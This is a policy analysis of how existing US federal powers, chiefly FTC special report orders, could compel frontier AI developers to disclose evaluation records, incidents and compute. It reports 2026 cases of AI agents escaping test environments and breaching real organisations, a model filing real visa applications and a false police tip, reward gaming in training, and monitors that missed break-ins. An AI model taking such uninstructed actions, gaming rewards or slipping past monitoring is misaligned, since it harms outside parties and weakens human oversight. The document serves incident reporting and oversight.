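# Using existing federal powers to compel AI safety information in the United States

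## What a compulsory information order is, and what AI developers must report today

A compulsory information order is a legally binding demand by a government agency that a company supply information. US federal agencies have issued such orders for more than a century. They use them to learn how an industry works, find out whether a particular firm broke the law, compile economic statistics and hear about accidents soon after they happen. Congress granted most of the underlying powers in broad terms, long before modern AI existed, and how far they apply to AI developers is unsettled in several respects.

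Those companies are the frontier developers, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They hold most of the evidence about whether the models are safe. A developer usually designs the tests of what its model can do and how it behaves, keeps the raw outputs, and sees the logs first when something goes wrong. In 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, repeatedly escaped from test environments and entered other organisations' computers. Such an escape is a control incident, an event in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach the limits its operator set. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the research institute GovAI, found that the public learned of these incidents from independent researchers, the developers' own announcements,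 companies that the agents had breached, and government evaluators. It does not list mandatory reports to an American authority among the sources.

No US federal law clearly requires a developer to report a breakout, as Fischer and Presta (2026) concluded in *AI Goes Off Script*. One statute comes fairly close. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require operators in sectors such as energy and banking to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, once the agency's rules take effect. Key details of those rules were still unsettled in late September 2026, according to Poireault (2026) in *Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*. Even when the rules are complete, the duty to report will fall mainly on the victim. A power company would have to report an intrusion by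 somebody else's AI agent, but the agent's developer would probably not have to report it unless its own systems were also harmed.

### Five kinds of order

Under existing law, five kinds of order could compel information from a frontier developer. The special report order covers the broadest subject matter. Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the competition and consumer protection agency, order companies to answer written questions, usually for an industry study. The FTC does not need to suspect wrongdoing. An order normally requires one set of answers by a fixed date, although the statute also permits annual reports. If a company ignores the order and then a formal notice of default, it faces a financial penalty for each further day, and the government can ask a federal court to compel an answer.

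A civil investigative demand is an administrative subpoena that an agency issues, without first going to a judge, to investigate a possible violation of law. The FTC and the Justice Department both use these demands, and the FTC sent them to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. Each demand is a one-off request within a single investigation, though investigators can follow it with others. A company that refuses is not fined automatically. The agency has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and a company that defies the judge's order risks punishment for contempt.

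The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, sends out industrial base surveys. These are mandatory questionnaires under Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute on the supply of goods and services for national defense. The bureau generally runs each survey once, to examine a particular supply chain. Willfully refusing to answer is a crime punishable by a fine or up to a year in prison. Like most of the Act, Section 705 lapses unless Congress periodically renews it.

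An agency that runs a statistical survey may use the answers only to produce statistics and may not regulate a company based on its answers. The Census Bureau, also part of the Commerce Department, is the best-known issuer of these surveys. Its business surveys are typically monthly, quarterly or annual. Many are mandatory, and companies that refuse to answer those face a fine, which is small relative to a frontier developer's budget.

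Unlike a questionnaire, a standing reporting order requires a report each time a defined event occurs. Since 2021, for example, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies that make or operate vehicles with automated driving systems to report certain crashes. The duty continues until the agency ends it, and a company that fails to report faces civil penalties that can increase with each violation and each day.

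For AI safety, the difference in timing between these orders matters at least as much as the difference in penalties. A special report order sent in January can uncover every breakout of the previous year, but it will miss one in February unless the FTC has asked for further reports. Only a standing reporting order is designed to capture future events, and no federal regulator has general authority over AI models as the highway agency does over cars. The other four kinds of order have the advantage that the FTC or the Commerce Department can issue each of them without finding that AI is a product it licenses or inspects.

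### From an accord to a directive

In 2026 the Trump administration chose a framework for AI that did not come from any of these powers. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the White House was drafting a voluntary procedure for vetting frontier models before release and that officials had no plans to publish it. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

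The signatories agreed that companies should set up four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Internal controls should monitor what models can do and how they behave, and should keep them from hacking into systems or entering them in unintended ways. An internal team should check that those controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator should check them again, and an independent committee of the board should receive reports from the other three layers. None of the layers involves reporting incidents to the government. The accord created no new regulatory requirements and has no penalties or timeline. Trump called it "morally binding". It leaves room for later laws or regulations, but *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described that reference as vague.

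The executive order that Trump signed on the same day changed federal terminology and did not give the accord legal backing. Federal agencies are to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". An official searching federal documents from after that date will need to use both terms, and will find AI developers called "SI companies".

Days later Trump named the leaders of a new body, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office. Stan noted that the Force had no statutory authority or budget.

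On 9 October the Force nevertheless issued what looked like a command. The day before, Anthropic had told the State Department that a model under test had filed visa applications on the department's public website. The Force's leaders declared that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm, in a statement published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried 2026). "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they wrote, calling it a critical national security obligation and adding that they would not tolerate delay. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold 2026) described this as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the firms.

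The statement is hard to treat as a compulsory information order because it cites no statute. It refers instead to the President's creation of the Force and to a memorandum of understanding with the leading laboratories. The Force has no legal powers of its own, and if the memorandum is the accord of 29 September, it contains no promise to report to the government and is not legally binding. A president who wants to impose a duty on private companies must find the authority in an act of Congress or in the Constitution, as the Supreme Court held in 1952 when it stopped President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. The statement also lacks the details an enforceable rule needs. It does not define an incident, name the office that should receive reports, or set a deadline beyond "immediately". Curi and her colleagues pointed out that it gave no enforcement mechanism or penalty for a company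 that stayed silent.

The demand still matters, because a developer that ignored the October statement would be ignoring officials who could soon send it a binding order. Ferguson could ask his fellow commissioners for special report orders, and his agency was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs both the industrial base surveys and the Census Bureau, attended the Force's meeting in November. Any legal obligation would come from the later order and the statute behind it, not from the October statement.

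The Force's follow-up points towards a voluntary system, at least for now. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, it adopted a charter that began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology, as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Michael was assigned to build a system through which laboratories would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards). According to a White House account of the meeting, the members discussed no new laws or rules. On 16 October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and CISA published practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during the training of advanced models. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building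 Block of AI Governance*, described those practices as voluntary too.

### The offer of lighter liability

By November the administration had turned to persuasion. The Force met again on 12 November, and its officials advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, possibly longer, to encourage AI companies to report critical incidents. Eastland (2026) reported this in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, citing an administration official who spoke anonymously because the meeting was private. The officials reasoned that earlier standards for taking action after a cyber incident might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing what they knew. Eastland called the advice a turnaround from the October warning.

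Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) gives a different account of the same meeting, based on a statement by an administration spokesperson. In this account, critical infrastructure providers, the likely victims of attacks, were the ones who should be able to come forward "without fear of legal consequences". AI developers came up under a separate item, on which Michael described progress towards national standards for reporting safety incidents. Both accounts may be right, since a relaxed enforcement policy could cover both groups, but the on-the-record account includes no promise to developers.

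A memo of 7 December took the idea further but left it somewhat unclear who benefits. *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (Stan, 2026) reports that the memo asks executive agencies to spend a year encouraging companies to volunteer information about cyber threats, and to propose changes to their rules that would reduce the legal risk of doing so. Companies would remain responsible for fixing the weaknesses they report. The memo also covers incidents that companies have no legal obligation to disclose. This seems inconsistent with the October statement, because if developers had a legal duty to report every incident involving their models, a policy encouraging voluntary reports would have little left to cover.

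The offer may be worth little to a developer. An agency can promise restraint in its own enforcement, but it cannot bind a state attorney general or a private plaintiff. Developers may also have less federal liability to be protected from than the term "safe harbour" implies. Fischer and Presta point out that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, requires proof that somebody intentionally gained unauthorised access, which is hard to show when an AI system acted without instructions. The FTC's investigation is probably the more serious federal threat, but if the agency forgives an incident in exchange for a voluntary report, it can no longer easily pursue that incident with a civil investigative demand.

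The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also gave legal protection to companies that share threat data, but its status is unclear. Reuters said in November that the act was due to expire the following month, whereas Stan wrote in December that Congress had let its protections lapse in January.

### What the state laws require

In the United States, the binding duties to report AI incidents come from state law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027.

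| State | Law | Applies from | Time limit for a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| New York | RAISE Act | Beginning of 2027 | 72 hours |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Beginning of 2027 | 72 hours |

In California the clock starts when the developer discovers the incident, and the ordinary report goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The time limits look strict. They apply, however, only to a "critical safety incident", and the California legislature gave that term four meanings:

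- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

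"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

The breakouts of 2026 were minor by the standards of that list. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, broke into a company's systems, but nobody was killed or injured and the damage was far below a billion dollars. Loss of control, the ordinary description of what happened, counts only if somebody is physically hurt. The clause on deception fits best, but an agent can get through a gap in a network restriction without deceiving anybody. The episode must also demonstrate an increased risk of catastrophe, which the developer is the first to judge. California officials said that the Hugging Face incident did not meet the reporting threshold, according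 to GovAI, and Fischer and Presta found no breakout that had clearly met it. They add that New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition. From January 2027, developers in those states will have less time to report, but the breakouts that went unreported in 2026 would mostly still fall outside the duty.

SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own if the federal one is at least substantially equivalent, so the national standards that Michael is preparing might one day substitute for the state report. The law also lets California pass incident reports to the federal government, but a report need only give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it arose from the developer's internal use of the model. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) observes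 that state laws require developers to report incidents but do not settle what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep. A developer could meet its duty with a few paragraphs and lawfully discard the logs needed to check them, unless another legal obligation required it to keep those logs.

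## Deciding what to ask for

An official who wants "safety data" from a frontier developer first has to turn that request into specific questions, because the developer's lawyers will probably read any question narrowly. The useful records concern evaluations, incidents and compute. Developers keep test transcripts, alerts from monitoring software, incident write-ups, chip invoices and cloud contracts, but outside organisations also hold a good share of the useful records.

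### Evaluation records

An evaluation record is the design, results and raw outputs of a test of a model's abilities or behaviour. The public mostly sees summaries. According to *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic publishes a system card describing a model's tests and behaviour with each release, and a risk report every three to six months. The transcripts behind these summaries log a model's reasoning and actions step by step, and one transcript of a hacking exercise can cover more than a day of work.

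A company's summary of its test transcripts can be wrong. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It called the three incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently mistaken the real internet for part of a simulation. It then studied the transcripts more thoroughly and reran the models from points partway through them. By 9 September Anthropic had concluded that the models too readily explained away evidence that their targets were real, and that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. An agency that had asked only for the July summary would have had an explanation that the company dropped within six weeks.

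Demanding every transcript would not work either, because no agency has the staff to read them all. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that also had internet access. The company noticed the gap in August, while assembling files for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and found a fourth break-in, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and a first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. An agency can ask how many transcripts exist, how the company searched them and what the search left out, and then choose a sample to see in full.

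The drafter should ask separately how many runs the tester started, how many it excluded, and why. A developer has good reason to leave broken or aborted runs out of its results, since they are a poor measure of the model's ability. But the break-ins happened in runs that had gone wrong because somebody had left internet access open by mistake. Even a run with the intended settings can go badly in a way that a score would hide. The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, ran a hacking exercise 43 times on Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A table showing only how often the model solved the exercise would omit those actions.

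Training leaves similar evidence. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on one model after seeing signs that it was gaming its rewards. During a month-long freeze in the spring, the company flagged more than a tenth of its training environments for defects (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so dismissed warnings are worth requesting too.

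An order cannot retrieve results from tests that never took place. Before the summer, for example, Anthropic had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. A written question can require the company to list the risks it recognises and state, for each one, which tests it ran on which model version, or that it ran none. It can also require the company to state which transcripts it reviewed. Anthropic generally checked only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the fact, so an answer of "we detected no escapes" might mean that nobody had read the relevant transcripts.

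Who holds this material depends on who ran the test. One outside partner built the tests behind all four break-ins that Anthropic found. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reported criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research. An order to a developer normally covers documents the developer has a legal right to obtain from a contractor, but a careful drafter names the evaluators in it or sends them orders as well. An American agency has no practical way to compel the British institute, so it would have to ask Anthropic for copies. The cloud provider is a poor source because it usually supplies the machines without reading what runs on them.

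Raw outputs are the most sensitive of these records. They can contain working attacks, stolen credentials and strangers' personal data; in one of the July incidents, Claude downloaded a real company's user data in bulk. Test questions also lose their value if they leak into training data. But sensitivity varies, and Anthropic chose to publish the transcript of its most worrying incident. Records of a finished test need to be produced only once, but each new model version makes the old answers less useful, so the request should recur with each version. It should also cover unreleased versions, since one of the models involved in the break-ins was an internal research model.

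### Incidents and near-misses

An official asking about incidents can borrow the wording of *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October 2026. It treats an agent's "significant uninstructed actions" as a control incident if they compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures that the operator imposed to define the task or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action, so the definition does not cover an agent obeying a malicious command hidden in a web page. An incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it counts even if nobody outside the company notices.

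A near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. Once the agent breaches its limits, the occurrence is a control incident, even if luck then prevents harm. For example, an agent that sends a harmful message has caused a control incident even if the recipient ignores it.

The breach of Hugging Face easily meets the definition, because OpenAI's agents used an unknown vulnerability to get out of a sealed test environment and then attacked another company. It was also an ordinary cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face.

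The visa case was different because nobody's systems were compromised. As Hoefer recounts, the Anthropic model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. Hoefer thinks this looks a lot like a control incident. The argument is weakest on whether the incident was "significant", because the 20 applications were incomplete and the department processed none of them.

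The Philadelphia tip is harder still. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in its form to suggest that it might have information. A lawyer could argue that the operator had instructed the model to do this. The reply would be that an operator implicitly forbids false statements to the police. Anthropic's own list of its models' unintended actions includes submitting a sensitive form on a real website when Claude should not have.

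| Case | Event | Developer learned of it | Affected party learned of it | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | Several weeks before OpenAI knew | When Hugging Face told it | Before OpenAI did | By 21 July 2026 |
| Anthropic model files visa applications | One in May 2026, 19 in August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |
| Anthropic model sends false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | Late September | 7 October | 9 October |

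The first row comes from Wheatley's *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (2026), and the visa dates come from Curi and colleagues. The date Anthropic notified the police comes from CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

Most of the delay came before detection. The police did not hear about the tip for 81 days, and for roughly the first ten weeks Anthropic did not know about it either. A developer that takes ten weeks to notice an event and then reports it within days can still meet a deadline that starts at discovery. If Anthropic had spotted the visa application in May, it might have prevented the 19 in August. The reporting date alone would not reveal such a delay, so the drafter needs to ask for the date of the event, the date somebody recognised it, the date the company told each affected party, and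 how the event was discovered.

The last item matters because developers' own detection is unreliable. According to Johnson, METR's president told Congress that companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor their models under test. New monitors that Anthropic tried, which read a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because that reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. An official who asks only for monitoring alerts will therefore not learn about events the monitors missed.

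Victims hold some of the records of an incident. Philadelphia police found the tip in their own files, marked as spam, after Anthropic alerted them. With open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, the developer may see nothing. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, therefore argue that reporting should cover everyone who supplies or deploys a model. The division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users is unsettled, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists it as future work.

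Incident records are sensitive in a different way from test outputs. Hoefer points out that a frank account of what failed and what engineers knew is also evidence for a plaintiff or a prosecutor. Anthropic left the affected organisations unnamed in its October report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Each incident warrants its own report when it happens. The NIST slides *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguish such formal notices to an authority from the continuous exchange of safety knowledge. Near-misses probably fit better in a regular return, because there could be a great many.

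### What GovAI would require

GovAI's brief of September 2026, by Zaheed Kara, recommends that existing state and EU reporting regimes cover near-misses as well as completed incidents, so that regulators can learn how systems fail before a failure is serious enough to cross a legal threshold. The difficulty is the number of reports this could require. Anthropic now runs software that blocks a model's attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and arguably every block is a near-miss. An agency could ask for counts by type, and for full details only where a person had to step in.

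Kara also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses. The inquiries into the Hugging Face breach were voluntary and limited, and they left important questions open. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an outside investigation. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closer to the proposal. For an initial eight weeks, it gives METR access to employees and to transcripts from beyond the period of the break-ins. But Anthropic agreed to it voluntarily, and any extension needs both sides' consent. An information order cannot appoint an investigator, but it can require the company to hand over an investigator's report, the terms of access and a list of anything it withheld.

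Careful wording could also put several of the brief's other five proposals partly into effect. An official's questions can cover training, evaluation and internal use, which agent acted, the company's plans for fixing the failure, and what data it keeps. Questions alone would not create a lasting duty to preserve data or the proposed pilot of safe harbours for early, candid reports.

### Compute

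Compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models, is easier to count than incidents. A developer can estimate the number of operations, or arithmetic steps, in a training run by multiplying the number of chips by the top speed of each chip, the running time and the share of top speed achieved in practice. For example, 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running for 90 days at 40% of top speed, perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Abandoned runs, later rounds of training and the work of generating training data can all add to the total, so the agency must specify in its question whether to include them. The Commerce Department proposed numerical reporting thresholds of this kind in 2024.

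A company can count the chips it owns on a given date from purchase and data-centre records. Rented capacity is best measured in chip-hours over a period. Cloud providers hold the rental contracts and bills, and they know who the customer is but usually not what the customer trained. In a 2023 paper for GovAI, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government ensure these providers verify their customers' identities. If an agency surveys both sides of a rental, it needs to ask each to name the other to avoid counting the same chips twice.

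Compute figures contain no dangerous instructions, but rivals can learn a company's plans and costs from them. Companies need to report training operations only once per run, while chips and rented capacity change constantly and are better reported quarterly.

These numbers help an official decide which companies to question, but they are a poor guide to which systems will misbehave. Matias and Zhang argue that compute thresholds cannot account for agents, whose risk depends on their autonomy, their tools and where they are deployed. The Philadelphia tip supports their argument, since it came from Haiku, Anthropic's small, cheap model line. An order limited to the largest training runs could have missed it.

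### One question drafted twice

Suppose an agency sent each developer this request:

> Describe any serious safety incidents involving your AI models in 2026 and the steps you took in response.

OpenAI would describe the Hugging Face breach, which is already public. Anthropic could leave out the visa applications and the police tip, because it has said that such cases had minimal real-world impact. A company might also read "your AI models" to mean only its released products. The wording does not require dates. A developer that had searched none of its transcripts could truthfully reply that it knew of no incidents.

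A better draft would read:

> List every occasion in 2026 when an AI agent running a model you developed submitted information to a computer system outside its assigned environment, altered such a system, or bypassed a restriction on one, where the operator had not specifically directed that action. Cover training, evaluation and internal use, including tests that contractors ran. For each occasion, state:
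>
> - the date it happened, the date anyone first recognised it and how, and the date you told each affected party;
> - the model version, its instructions, the affected party, and whether you still hold the transcript;
> - how many times you or a contractor ran the same task, and in how many runs this happened.
>
> Identify any transcripts from 2026 that you have not searched.

The draft now covers all three cases, and the company no longer decides what is serious. The word "specifically" brings in the Philadelphia tip, since Anthropic told the model to make up tasks but did not tell it to write to the police. The final line prevents a company that has not looked from returning a blank list without explanation. The draft will also bring in trivial events, such as a test agent signing up for a newsletter, which the agency will have to sift through. It still leaves out near-misses, because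 the agent's action must have taken effect outside its environment. Those need a companion question about how often a person or a monitor stopped an agent from taking such an action.

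## Ordering special reports from the Federal Trade Commission

The 1914 act that created the FTC also gave it the power to demand written reports. Section 6(b) lets the Commission require companies to file "annual or special" reports and to answer specific questions in writing. The questions may concern a company's "organization, business, conduct, practices, management, and relation to other corporations", and the Commission sets the form and the deadline. On any ordinary reading, "practices" includes how a developer tests its models.

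### Who has to answer

The power covers almost any business in the country. The current statute, *15 U.S.C. § 46*, exempts banks, savings and loan institutions, federal credit unions, and common carriers such as telephone companies. No frontier developer falls into these categories. Even an exempt company may have to answer if the FTC needs its records to study a non-exempt industry, so a bank could face questions about an AI agent it bought from a developer.

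The FTC can also study businesses that it cannot prosecute. Airlines are exempt from Section 5, the FTC's main enforcement provision, but not from Section 6. The FTC could therefore send special report orders to three airlines in October 2026, although the Transportation Department polices their unfair practices.

The FTC Act defines a corporation as a company that does business for its own profit or that of its members, so a nonprofit evaluator such as METR might refuse an order. It is therefore safer to send the order to the developer, even when a nonprofit ran the test. OpenAI's operating company is a for-profit business, although a nonprofit foundation has a controlling role in it. The company has already received two special report orders, and Anthropic has received one.

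### From proposal to court order

FTC staff begin a study by drafting the questions and choosing the recipients, usually nine or fewer because a tenth would trigger paperwork clearance. The commissioners then vote on a resolution that authorises the study. For the 2025 study of companion chatbots, the FTC's two-page *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information* cited media reports that companies had released chatbots without adequately checking the risks to children. It directed staff to use "any and all compulsory process". That phrase covers subpoenas and civil investigative demands as well as special reports, so the FTC could use them to follow up on an evasive answer under the same resolution.

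The Commission can order special reports by a majority vote of the commissioners taking part. Only two commissioners voted on the personalized pricing orders of October 2026, so either one could have stopped them.

The FTC sent its chatbot orders by courier on 10 September 2025, with a letter telling each company to hold a call with FTC staff by 25 September about timing and format (FTC 2025). Within 14 days of receiving the order, a company had to identify any question it could not fully answer from its own records and name whoever held the missing information. The full report was due 45 days after service, and a company official had to swear to it.

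The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) also invited the companies to propose narrower questions and definitions. Most of the bargaining probably happens at this stage, in private. The public can read the template that the FTC sent, but not the changes that staff accepted. Even if the Commission votes to demand raw test transcripts, staff could drop that request in a telephone call with a company, so they need to decide beforehand which requests they will not give up.

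A company that misses the deadline receives a notice of default, and a daily fine begins if it still has not filed 30 days later. The statute set the fine at $100, and inflation adjustments had raised it to $698 by 2025. A year of fines would total about $255,000, a trivial sum for a frontier developer. A person who willfully makes a false statement in a required report faces a heavier penalty of up to three years in prison.

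A lawsuit to compel filing is a more serious threat than fines to a company that does not respond. Section 9 of the act lets a federal district court order the company to file, and a company that defies the court is in contempt. The government does not have to sue for the fines first.

Once the answers are in, staff analyse them and usually draft a public report, and the commissioners vote on whether to release it. Section 6(b) does not require a report or set a deadline for one. If the FTC publishes one, it must combine or anonymise confidential commercial information.

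### Line of Business: yearly reports from 450 manufacturers

The recent studies all used one-off orders. In the 1970s, the FTC tried requiring annual reports on a large scale, in a program called Line of Business.

The program grew out of the merger wave of the 1960s. Large manufacturers had bought businesses in unrelated industries and published one set of accounts for all of them, so outsiders could no longer tell which industries were unusually profitable. In 1970 FTC staff began to design a form that would divide every company's figures among the same set of market categories. On the form's four schedules, a company identified itself and its subsidiaries, described its lines of business, gave the revenue, costs, profits and assets of each line, and reconciled the totals with its published accounts. The FTC planned to use the totals for each market to choose industries for antitrust investigation.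 It also hoped to publish them for investors, managers and scholars.

Before sending the orders, the FTC ran a limited survey on 1973 data, published a revised draft of the form in April 1975, heard twenty witnesses and considered nearly 100 written comments. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, had to clear such forms at the time, and it approved this one. In August 1975 the FTC sent the orders to about 450 of the largest manufacturers. In a companion survey, Corporate Patterns, it asked some 1,100 companies for the value of the goods their factories had shipped in 1972.

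Many of the companies refused. Recipients of Line of Business orders filed 180 motions asking the FTC to quash the orders, and 390 companies tried to quash their Corporate Patterns orders. The FTC denied the motions, although it dropped a requirement that each company rank itself in every product category. Some firms had already sued over the earlier version of the form. Seven corporations won a preliminary injunction in Delaware in February 1975, according to a later opinion in *A. O. Smith Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission*. Twelve more brought a class action in New York, *Aluminum Company of America v. FTC* (1975). The FTC then sued the holdouts in Washington. It won in the district court in April 1977 and on appeal in the D.C. Circuit's *Appeal of FTC Line of Business Report Litigation* (1978).

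The companies did not dispute on appeal that Section 6(b) gave the FTC power to demand reports. They argued that sending an identical form to hundreds of firms amounted to making a regulation, and the Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to give public notice and take comments before it does that. The court disagreed, holding that a demand for a report is an investigative act, like a subpoena, and that Section 6(b) does not require rulemaking procedures for it. This is probably the most useful part of the ruling for anyone planning a regular report on AI safety, because rulemaking can take years.

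The firms also objected that Corporate Patterns repeated a question the Census Bureau had already asked them. Federal law protects a company's copy of its census return from other agencies, but the court held that this protection does not extend to the facts in the copy. The FTC could ask an identical question as long as it did not demand an identical answer. By the same reasoning, a developer that had reported its chip purchases to the Census Bureau could not refuse to tell the FTC about them.

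The district court invited affidavits on cost from five companies and heard their witnesses. It found that even the most extravagant estimates were tiny compared with the companies' budgets. The appeals court upheld this finding and added that a company objecting to the cost must show that an order would seriously disrupt its normal operations. It rejected the companies' fears about leaks as premature, since the FTC had not yet decided to publish anything about an individual firm.

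Nine of the companies were already defending themselves in cases before the FTC, and they objected that the agency's trial lawyers would read their reports. The court said they could object in those cases to how the FTC might use the information, but had no right to withhold it. OpenAI and Anthropic would be in much the same position if they received a special report order now, because the FTC is already investigating both.

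The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left the companies no alternative but to comply, according to *Analysis of the FTC Line of Business and Corporate Patterns Reports Litigation* (1979). Their resistance had still delayed the FTC by years. GAO (1979) found that, four rounds into the program, the FTC had published no reports and achieved none of its objectives, mainly because of the litigation.

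GAO also found that the FTC had spent about $1.2 million on the program over five years. The FTC estimated that an average form took 960 hours and cost $24,000 to complete, so the companies' costs for four annual rounds could exceed $37 million. Five of the litigating companies gave much higher figures, from $150,000 to $3 million each. The district court thought these were inflated because the companies had apparently assumed they must supply better data than the form required. The FTC surveyed 30 firms that had filed, and the 17 that replied reported costs of $1,500 to $100,000. GAO did not settle the dispute, but it told the FTC to determine whether the program's benefits justified its cost.

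Congress restricted the Line of Business program the next year. Under the *Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980*, the FTC could use the program's answers only for statistics, only its sworn staff could read an individual firm's report, and nobody could publish data that identified a firm. The agency had to collect evidence for law enforcement separately. It never extended the program beyond the 1977 data. The same act stopped the FTC from studying the insurance business unless a congressional committee asked it to. Some of the act's other restrictions lasted only until September 1982, according to a law review note, *FTC Improvements Act of 1980*.

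The restrictions on the Line of Business program apply only to that program, so Section 6(b) still covers annual reports. Requiring annual reports from frontier developers would also involve far fewer companies than Line of Business did, and so would probably lead to fewer lawsuits, though one determined company could still delay its own answers for years. Annual reports may be too slow for AI, but the FTC collected quarterly financial reports from manufacturers until the Census Bureau took over in the early 1980s.

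### Five recent studies

| Study | Orders sent | Recipients | Vote | First findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media and video streaming | December 2020 | 9 | 4–1 | September 2024 (45 months) |
| AI partnerships | January 2024 | 5 | 3–0 | January 2025 (12 months) |
| Surveillance pricing | July 2024 | 8 | 5–0 | January 2025 (6 months; preliminary) |
| Companion chatbots | September 2025 | 7 | 3–0 | None found by early December 2026 |
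| Personalized pricing | October 2026 | 9 | 2–0 | Answers due around mid-December 2026 |

The FTC sent orders for its social media study to Amazon (for its streaming service Twitch), ByteDance, Discord, Facebook, Reddit, Snap, Twitter, WhatsApp and YouTube. It asked how the companies gathered personal data, chose which advertisements and posts to show, measured engagement, and treated children and teenagers. Commissioner Noah Phillips voted against the orders. He thought that they covered too many loosely related topics and that the companies were too different for their answers to be comparable. The majority replied that the public knew very little about these companies, despite the amount of information they held about people.

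Staff eventually reported that the companies collected large amounts of data about users and non-users, could keep much of it indefinitely, and often treated teenagers like adults. Some did not delete all of a user's data when asked. The findings were substantial but mostly described practices in 2019 and 2020, and Twitter had changed its owner and name before they appeared. An AI safety study that took as long would describe models that few people still used. Phillips's complaint about the study's breadth looks stronger now than it did at the time.

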